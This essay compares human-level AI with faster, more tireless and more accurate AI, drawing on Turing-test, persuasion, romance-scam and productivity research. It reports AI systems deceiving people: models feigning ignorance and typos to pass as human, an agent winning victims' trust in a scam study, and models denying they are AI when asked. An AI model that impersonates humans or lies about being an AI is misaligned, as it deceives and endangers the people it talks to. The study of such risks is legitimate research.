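# Is Human-Level AI Dangerous, or Only AI That Is Faster and Makes Fewer Mistakes?

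## What is being compared?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) usually means a system that can do what a competent person can do, whether at one task or at most of them. The term specifies a level of ability but not how fast the system works, how long it can keep going or how often it makes mistakes, and computers and people tend to differ a good deal on these points. Large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write text of their own, now meet the description at many tasks and exceed it at some.

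Discussions of the danger from human-level AI often fail to separate ability from speed and accuracy. A machine that can write ten thousand convincing fraudulent letters in a few hours, without a spelling mistake, raises a different worry from a machine that can write one, even though each letter takes the same skill. Two imaginary systems help to separate these factors.

System A converses as well as a person and no better. It takes as long to reply as a person would, tires towards the end of a long day and makes as many mistakes as a person. System B has the same ability, so A can answer any question and follow any argument that B can. But B works faster, never tires and makes fewer mistakes. If B turns out to be much more dangerous than A, the reason must be something other than ability.

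### How A and B can differ

In this comparison, ability means being able to do what a competent person can do at a task, regardless of how fast, how often or how reliably. Several other quantities can therefore change while ability stays the same.

*Serial speed* is how quickly one running copy of a system completes steps that must be done in order. Reading a detective novel requires such steps, since chapter nine makes little sense before chapter eight. A fast reader finishes in a weekend and a slow one in a month, but both learn who committed the crime.

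*Throughput* is how much work all the running copies of a system finish in a given time. A supermarket that opens ten tills instead of one can serve about ten times as many customers an hour, but each basket takes as long to scan as before. People call both serial speed and throughput "fast", which causes confusion because adding copies may not finish a single task any sooner. For example, ten readers cannot finish one novel in a tenth of the time.

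*Copying* means starting another running instance of a system that can do everything the original can. A bakery that wants a second master baker has to spend years training one, whereas software can be copied quickly and the copy can do the same work, provided someone pays for the computer it runs on. Copying raises throughput but does not increase serial speed.

*Tirelessness* means working at all hours without a drop in attention or quality. A night porter still knows the rules at 4 a.m., but is more likely to let a stranger in without checking than at 8 p.m.

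*Error rate* is the chance that a system gets a given step wrong. Suppose two pharmacists can fill the same prescriptions, but one misreads 1 label in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. Over 5,000 labels, the first will make about 50 mistakes, and the second will more likely than not make none.

*Consistency* means behaving the same way whenever the same situation recurs, whether or not the behavior is correct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is consistent but always wrong.

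Speed and accuracy are not fully separate from ability, because doing a task at all requires some of each. A pharmacist who misreads every label cannot do the job, and neither can an interpreter who needs an hour for each sentence. A and B both meet this minimum, but B far exceeds it, and the comparison is about what the extra speed and accuracy add.

### Turing's game and his wrong sum

The distinction between a computer's speed and its range of abilities is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that a single digital computer, given enough storage and the right program, can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart". He gave the example of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have run about 100 times slower than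 the electronic machine at Manchester, which was itself slow by the standards of 1950. With the same storage, it could in principle have carried out the same computations.

That paper is better known for the imitation game, now called the Turing test. In its original form, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who puts typewritten questions to both and must decide which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures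 belong to the prediction and not to the test, though later writers often treat them as the pass mark.

In Turing's short example of the questioning, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

The correct sum is 105721. The hundreds column should give 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, with the 1 carried from the tens. Anyone who forgets that 1 gets 16 and writes 6 instead of 7. The computer scientist Jeroen Fokker notes in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity* that a human calculator is likely to make just this slip in a sum with confusingly many carries. The pause also helps the witness seem human, since an instant answer might have shown that it was a machine.

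IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* treats the slip as a trick, because a mathematician of Turing's quality is unlikely to have left the mistake there by accident. Turing's own paper gives this reading good support. He considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine with a few arithmetic problems "because of its deadly accuracy", and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. But Fokker also reports a suggestion by the writer Douglas Hofstadter that the machine may really do arithmetic the way people do, and may have dropped the carry by accident. The interrogator sees the same six digits in both cases, so cannot tell from them whether the machine is system B making a deliberate mistake or something much closer to system A making a human one.

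Turing did not think computers were infallible, and in his reply to the objection he distinguished two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" is a hardware fault that makes the machine depart from its design. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement from a machine that is working as designed, for instance because a generalisation from past cases failed. Language models make many mistakes even when their hardware works perfectly, so the error rates that matter for A and B are mostly rates of false conclusions.

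Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. He said so in a 1952 BBC discussion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* by Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied his radio scripts. Programmers have since used such tricks. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would attribute its bad grammar and patchy knowledge to youth and a second language. It made headlines in 2014 for supposedly passing the test, a claim Proudfoot rejects.

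None of this makes the test flawed for Turing's purpose, which was to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw no sense in penalising "a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane", so he used typewritten messages to hide voice and appearance. It may well be reasonable to ignore speed and arithmetic mistakes too when judging whether a machine can think, but there is less reason to ignore them when judging how dangerous it is.

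### The game with modern systems

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen have run the three-party form of the game with language models. They gave their first results in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and added a longer version of the experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. The machines were three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included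 to check whether the interrogators were paying attention.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

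Over 1,023 games, the persona made a large difference. With it, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%), far more often than they picked the real person. Without it, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36% of games. Adding the persona raised LLaMa's rate from 38% to 56%. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 23% of games and GPT-4o, which had only the plain prompt, in 21%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59.3%. That is only marginally above chance statistically, but matching chance is enough to pass. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%, so the interrogators could still spot a weak imitation.

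The experiment also had to deal with speed. A language model can produce a line of chat far sooner than a person can type it, and a reply that appeared at once would have settled the matter. Jones and Bergen therefore held back each machine message for a time that they calculated roughly as follows:

delay = 1 second + 0.3 seconds × characters in the reply + 0.03 seconds × characters in the message it answers + some thinking time

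A formula set the machine's delay, in place of Turing's 30-second pause. For a 60-character reply to a 40-character question, the delay is 1 + 18 + 1.2 = 20.2 seconds, plus any thinking time. At 0.3 seconds a character, the machine appears to type 200 characters a minute, or about 40 words, an ordinary pace for a person. A message of the maximum length, 300 characters, would take a minute and a half of a five-minute game to type. The interrogator saw the same typing animation for both witnesses.

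Models also had to disguise their accuracy. A gap in a witness's knowledge was among the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts. One interrogator judged a witness to be human for not knowing "something that any AI should know", and another because the witness had made an error and so felt more human. Jones and Bergen observe that a modern model apparently has to feign ignorance to do well. Bergen went further in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release on the study, and attributed the models' success to their making mistakes as a person would. That is probably too simple, because interrogators most often cited language style and the flow of the conversation, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Still, mistakes counted in a witness's favour, unlike in most examinations.

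### Why a pass does not separate A from B

Passing the Turing test shows that a machine has some minimum level of conversational ability, at least for short chats with strangers. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks alone cannot explain a pass, because every game compares the machine with a real person, and it has to seem more human than about half of them. A system that could not follow a conversation would not do that well. Whether this level of ability is dangerous in itself is a separate question.

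Above a minimum level of ability, the Turing test pass rate is a poor guide to how capable a system is. GPT-4.5 scored 36% or 73% depending on whether its prompt described a persona to play. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, partly because some interrogators thought ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The test hardly measures the differences between A and B. The delay hides any difference in serial speed. Interrogators see one conversation at a time, so they can't observe throughput or copying, and 15 minutes is too short for fatigue to show. Consistency would show only if an interrogator could ask the same witness the same question over many games, which the design did not allow. Error rate is the one difference that could appear in a transcript, but the successful strategy is to seem more error-prone than one is.

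A reader who knows what to look for may still be able to tell a machine's answers from a person's, even when both are equally good. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to do so. The texts might contain no information about their source, or the judge might miss the information that is there. They collected written answers to questions about short social stories, from people and from GPT-5, and kept only those that earned full marks, which comes close to holding ability fixed. A simple statistical classifier still told the sources apart with 92.5% accuracy, helped by GPT-5's denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Human judges did only somewhat better than chance. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's, while GPT-5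 as a judge scored about 2 on both. Many people still relied on length, which had helped identify answers from the older GPT-4 but no longer did.

The model that gave these answers was not told to pass as human. Typing errors would be less useful for detecting a model that adds them deliberately, and finished text does not show how long it took to write.

Turing wrote that a man who tried to pass himself off as a computer would be found out at once through "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Similarly, A cannot pass for B, because it cannot work faster or more accurately than it already does. B can pass for A by delaying its answers and making occasional arithmetic mistakes, although GPT-4.5's 36% suggests that someone may first have to tell it how to behave. To find out which of the two is answering, a tester has to stop rewarding resemblance to a person and instead time the replies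 and count the mistakes over a long run of work.

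## Is passing as a person in conversation dangerous by itself?

One answer is that a machine able to pass the Turing test would soon bring about the end of humanity. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, set out the argument for this in order to reject it. They had organised the 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London that made Eugene Goostman famous, and they maintained that the chatbot really had passed. The argument has two premises:

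- A machine that passes the Turing test has reached human-level intelligence.
- Once machines reach human-level intelligence, people soon lose control and humanity as we know it ends.

Warwick and Shah attribute the claim about the test to Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, and the claim about losing control to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They say Kurzweil expects a singularity, in which each generation of intelligent machines designs a more intelligent one until events are beyond human control. Kurzweil's own description in *Reinventing humanity* is less bleak, because he expects people to merge with their machines.

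If both premises were true, a pass in June 2014 should have begun the end of humanity. Warwick and Shah observe that humanity survived, so at least one premise must be false. They reject the claim that a pass shows human-level intelligence.

### Does a pass show human-level intelligence?

Warwick and Shah's main reason is that the test examines only communication, which is one part of human intelligence, and that Turing never said it measured more. They also describe a test at the Royal Society in which a technical fault apparently stopped the chatbot Cleverbot from answering. The judge tried "good day", then "silence is golden", then "shhh", got no reply for five minutes and recorded a verdict of "unsure". Under the scoring that Warwick and Shah use, a machine passes if judges fail to identify it at least 30% of the time, and "unsure" counts as failing to identify it. A switched-off computer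 could therefore pass, though nobody would credit it with human-level intelligence.

This is a good objection to the scoring rule but a weaker one to the test in general. In Jones and Bergen's version, the judge cannot answer "unsure", and a witness who never replied would probably lose to anyone who did.

Shanahan's position is also more modest than the premise. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he denied that the chatbot had passed and said that Turing would have required "much longer conversations" as a sign of human-level AI. He and his critics agree that fooling a third of the judges for five minutes shows very little. Kurzweil comes closer to accepting the premise. He also dismissed the 2014 result, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he still calls the test the right measure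 of human-level intelligence, given the right rules.

He agreed on demanding rules with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for a bet, and published them in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the three people.

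A longer conversation can give better evidence than a shorter one, just as an hour's driving test shows more than a trip round the block. Warwick and Shah mock the idea that length could matter so much, because it seems to imply some moment between five and ten minutes at which humanity is doomed, but the evidence can improve without any such moment.

Models have since passed in a stricter format than the one used in 2014. Both GPT-5 and LLaMa passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that interrogators picked the person over LLaMa in only 44% of games. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with no time limit, using the older model GPT-4-Turbo, and only one participant misidentified it. They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but they also used a weaker model, so it is hard to say how much of the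 difference comes from time. Fifteen minutes is an eighth of Kurzweil's two hours.

Even passing a two-hour test would reveal little about a machine's ability to do work other than conversation. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of their games, and skill at small talk is poor evidence that a machine can design a better machine, which the singularity requires. So Warwick and Shah are probably right that passing does not establish human-level intelligence in all areas. But they don't examine the other premise, saying only that Kurzweil's argument "may or may not also be wrong". Their paper gives no reason to think that machines with human-level ability at most tasks would be safe, and it doesn't discuss the smaller harms that a machine good at conversation could do.

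### Impersonation

Warwick had mentioned one of those harms himself in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). He said that a computer that can trick someone into thinking it is a trusted person is "a wake-up call to cybercrime". Bergen told UC San Diego much the same twelve years later, citing bots that persuade people to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

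Passing the Turing test shows only that a machine can pass as a stranger. To pass as a particular person, such as the target's sister or bank manager, it would also need facts about that person, and perhaps their voice or face.

A chatbot that passes as a person can take over a human fraudster's side of a conversation, so the fraudster can leave the keyboard or run a second conversation at the same time. Most of the extra harm then depends on how many conversations the fraudster can run. With persuasion, however, speed also seems to make each conversation more effective.

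### Persuasion at two speeds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after the chat. In most chats, the researchers told the model to argue for that position using one of eight strategies, picked at random. They compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

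The best strategy was to offer facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Conversation mattered much more, moving participants 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Training after the initial stage also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently after that stage, were 3.5 points apart, whereas the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points.

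The more persuasive models and strategies tended to produce more checkable claims, but also more false claims. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

A well-informed person can offer facts too, so these results do not show whether the models had any advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.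 The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The researchers also slowed the AI down. They limited it to messages of about the length that the debaters had written, and made it wait about as long before replying. Here is how each persuader did:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect on opinion, compared with full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
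| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | (baseline) |

When the AI was limited to human speed and message length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. This is about as close as any experiment comes to comparing systems A and B, since the same models took both roles. The limited AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, who moved opinion by about 9.7 points after coaching, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. Roughly, then, skill adds about five points over an ordinary person, and writing faster and longer messages adds about four more.

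The experiment changed message length and delay together, so it cannot separate their effects. But a person can't write long messages without long delays. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take more than eight and a half minutes to write, and six would take over 50 minutes, while the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra length persuades people because it leaves room for more claims. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. System B's lower error rate would therefore add little to its persuasiveness. Tirelessness gave the AI no visible advantage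 either, because the human persuaders were no less effective in their later conversations than in their earlier ones.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised them by about 21p. The researchers did not test a slowed AI here, so it is unclear how much of the AI's lead came from its speed.

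There are good reasons to doubt that effects of this size would carry over to an election. The researchers paid people to take part, and all the conversations were in text between strangers. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinion, or any effect on a new donation.

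The number of conversations may matter more than any of this. The fundraisers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. At 14 minutes each, that is over 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Ten thousand copies of the slowed AI could hold as many conversations in 14 minutes, even if no copy were faster or more persuasive than a good debater. But they would need 10,000 people willing to discuss politics with a stranger, and running more copies would not make those people easier to find.

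### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster strikes up a friendship or romance by text, builds trust over weeks, and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part by the gangs. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust before passing them to senior staff, who took the money.

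The researchers tested whether a language model could do the trust-building. They told 22 volunteers they would chat with two people over WhatsApp for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a similar backstory. The agent waited before replying, often for minutes, made small typing errors and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

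Of the volunteers, 46% installed the app at the AI's request and 18% at the person's. They also reported trusting the AI more. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. A week of chat is closer to the "much longer conversations" that Shanahan wanted, although the volunteers were not trying to work out whether they were talking to a machine.

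The study had so few participants that the difference in installations comes to about six volunteers. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the difference may be due to which app people wanted. The human partners were university recruits who lacked the months of practice a real scammer has. Installing a free app is also very different from handing over one's savings.

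The delays removed the AI's advantage in serial speed, so speed cannot explain why it did better. Skill may partly explain it, but patience probably does too. Volunteers described the AI as a good listener, always pleasant and interested in everything they said, and they sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. A person could be that attentive to one stranger for a week, but would find it much harder with dozens at once, as the scam workers' job requires.

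Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. All 34 people the researchers interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, but mostly to translate messages, polish their tone or draft replies. Nobody reported an operation that had automated the whole scam. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more of the compounds.

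### One chatbot and one fraudster

Suppose a fraud gang replaces one of its workers with system A, which converses as well as the worker and no faster. If each victim needs 15 minutes of attention a day, either the worker or A can handle 48 victims, one at a time, in a 12-hour shift. A will also win over about the same share of them. It therefore does about as much harm as one human fraudster, which is serious for the victims but not new.

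We can then add the improvements that lead towards system B one by one. If the chatbot works around the clock without tiring, it can handle 96 victims, twice as many as the worker. If it also has the same advantage in gaining compliance as the AI in the WhatsApp experiment, which is a generous assumption, it succeeds about two and a half times as often. Together, these two improvements make it about five times as harmful as the worker. Running 1,000 copies multiplies the harm by up to 1,000, even if each copy is no better than system A.

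The true multiple would be smaller, because chat is only part of the crime. Gangs still give the final stage to their most skilled people, who must improvise when a victim resists and also run the fake investment sites. In the Myanmar division, the senior staff and everyone else who did not chat with victims numbered about 39. If chatbots brought in 1,000 times as many trusting victims, those 39 people could not rob them all. A gang would also have to automate their work, which takes more than conversation.

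One human-speed chatbot differs from one human fraudster in a few ways unrelated to volume. It lets someone with poor English or no charm converse as well as someone fluent and charming. Nobody has to be trafficked to operate it, which is a real gain, but this also removes a worker who might escape and talk to the police or to researchers, as most of those whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had done. The company that runs the model could in principle notice the fraud and cut it off, but this was not much of a safeguard at the time of the study. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to pose as a person, then asked them five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models denied it every time. The researchers also ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but only for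 innocent remarks, because a scammer who is still building trust writes much as a friend would.

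## How much faster and more tireless are AI systems than people?

The chatbot in the fraud gang example wrote at a person's pace. Real models can write much faster, but how much faster they work depends on what you measure.

### Words per minute

People type at about 40 words a minute, talk at about 150 and read silently at about 240. Language models write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. On *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of end-to-end physics research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.73 hours and about 180,000 tokens per task. That is 29 tokens a second, or roughly 1,300 words a minute.

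| | Words per minute | Astra's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 | 33 times |
| Person speaking | 150 | 9 times |
| Person reading silently | 240 | 5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra on a research task | 1,300 | |

OpenAI's other models wrote about 24 to 33 tokens a second on the same benchmark. These rates include the time spent waiting, so the models write faster when nothing interrupts them. Some developers also sell a fast mode, in which the same model writes faster at a higher price per token.

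Astra took an average of 1.73 hours per task and made 194 tool calls in that time, or one every 32 seconds. In a tool call, the model stops writing, runs a program or a search, and waits for the result. Doubling Astra's writing speed would therefore cut the time by less than half. If these waits took up a third of the time, doubling the writing speed would cut the average task from 104 minutes to 69, and instant writing would cut it to 35.

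Much of what a model writes is also intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read. Current models reason at length before they answer, and some need far more text than others to reach the same result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 50 problems in theoretical physics. Astra wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem and solved 49. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, wrote about 460,000 per problem, 25 times as many, and solved only 27. The amount of text a model writes is therefore a poor measure of its productivity.

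### A day of physics for $2.33

Finished work is a better basis for comparison. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for research problems whose answers nobody had published. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. One problem was about the behaviour of a kind of black hole. A physicist who had already published a similar calculation needed about a day to adapt it, and the researchers estimate other experts would have needed several days.

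Each model ran as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agents could search the web and write programs, but received no hints. Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to its equation. The 50 problems cost $116.28 in total, or $2.33 each. A physicist who costs an employer $400 a day and takes a day per problem would cost about 170 times as much.

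If Astra wrote at the same pace as on FrontierPhysics, 18,400 tokens would take between ten and eleven minutes. An eight-hour day is about 45 times as long, but this comparison is rough because the two benchmarks involve different amounts of waiting. Astra also read about 44,000 words per problem, not counting text the system had stored from earlier steps. Reading that much would take a person three hours.

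People still did a good deal of the work. The physicists chose the problems and knew how to solve them. The organisers then rewrote many of the questions so that each had a numerical answer that a program could check. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Outside a benchmark, somebody would have to check the answers without a reference answer.

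*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the popular claim that AI does professional tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. The claim counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work. If a physicist spends an hour writing out a problem and another hour checking the answer, a day's calculation takes about two hours and ten minutes with Astra's help, so the speedup is less than fourfold instead of 45-fold.

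A well-defined calculation also comes late in a research project, after someone has found a theory worth studying and a question worth asking about it. Chandra and colleagues' impression, based on experience rather than measurement, is that current agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. If they are right, the 45-fold advantage applies only to the part of physics that AI does best.

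### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, an average of around 21 lines a second, day and night.

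It is fairer to compare the agents' 24 days with an earlier formalization than with the decades that the original proof took, because those mathematicians had to discover the proof, and the agents mostly had to translate it. Han (2026) reports in the newspaper China Science Daily (*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*) that 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. The original proof of that theorem runs to 255 pages. At the same number of pages a year, they would have needed about 350 years to formalize the whole classification.

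This exaggerates the difference, because the earlier team had to formalize a lot of basic algebra first, and Lean now has a large library of it. But the gap would probably still be very large after any reasonable correction. Han also describes a team led from Tsinghua University whose AI system formalized Feit–Thompson and three further theorems in about seven months. In early September, a team member said that the full classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

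The agents had plenty of human help. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and they gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The agents found 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. For the most serious, Axiom developed a new argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the subject.

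Lean checked the 43 million lines automatically, so people didn't have to, and the agents could find out at once whether a step worked. Few kinds of work have such a fast and reliable check, which makes formal mathematics close to a best case for AI speed.

### Around the clock

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI system that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours. The factor rises to about 4.7 if the employee takes five weeks off a year.

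Astra's average FrontierPhysics task cost $26.91, or about $15.60 an hour, so running one copy for a whole week would cost around $2,600. Working through the night finishes a job sooner but does not make it cheaper. If the agent needs a person's permission to continue, the job may not even finish sooner. An agent that asks a question at 5 p.m. on Friday may wait 64 hours for an answer on Monday morning.

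Being tireless also means keeping up the quality of the work over long periods, which earlier agents did badly. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a loop and never recovered.

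Part of the difficulty is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the system has to keep compressing its earlier work into summaries, which may omit something that matters later. The Tsinghua system seems to have coped with this much better. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days (220 hours, or five and a half working weeks) and involved hundreds of such compressions. But it had a proof checker to catch its mistakes, and it passed doubtful cases to people.

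### Twenty million researchers

Copying adds far more than long hours do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many researchers' worth of work a single company could run on its computers. They start from the number of tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10^13. They then divide by the number of tokens that a model writes on a task that would take a researcher one eight-hour day. On RE-Bench, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So the estimate is:

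10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The true number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading AI companies employ.

The 20 million figure comes mainly from running many copies rather than from serial speed. At 29 tokens a second each, about four million copies produce 10^13 tokens a day. Each copy does the work of five researchers because it works three times as many hours (24 a day instead of eight) and is only about 1.7 times as fast as a person.

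The most important assumption is that a system able to do expert-level AI research would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it cost ten times as much, the same computers would support 2 million researchers instead of 20 million. Prices give some idea of the uncertainty. At TheoPhysEval's $2.33 for a day's calculation, 20 million researchers would cost about $17 billion a year. If a researcher-day cost as much as the average FrontierPhysics task, the total would be nearly $200 billion. These are list prices, and OpenAI would presumably pay less to use its own model.

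The number of tokens per day's work is just as uncertain. Astra used about 1/27 as many tokens on a problem in TheoPhysEval as Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher-day, which would put the workforce above the top of their range. But a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model. Including the cost of the text it read, Astra's work cost $126 per million tokens it wrote, compared with $1.63 for DeepSeek's. OpenAI probably could not generate 10^13 tokens a day if they all came from its most expensive model.

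The calculation also allocates all of OpenAI's capacity to research and none to its customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Even so, 1% of the capacity would support 200,000 researchers on the central estimate. They might not speed up AI research in proportion to their number, since they might duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

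Li and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reach similarly large numbers in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* by counting chips. They used projected shipments of a scarce type of memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Using today's most capable models, those agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, there would be about 1.9 billion agents. Each could work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so together they would work the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. Li and Bye don't estimate how fast or how well the agents would work, and they warn that delays in building data centres could slow the chips' deployment.

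### One fast copy or many slower ones

The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips suit the work better. Running an agent takes fast memory as well as fast calculation, because the chip must fetch the model from memory repeatedly as it generates text.

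That memory traffic forces a choice between serial speed and throughput. Each time a chip fetches part of the model, it can use that part to write the next token for many copies at once. Serving more copies together lowers the cost per token but slows each copy, which has to wait for the whole group. For example, a set of chips might run 100 copies at 30 tokens a second each, for a total of 3,000 tokens a second, or 10 copies at 100 tokens a second each, for a total of only 1,000.

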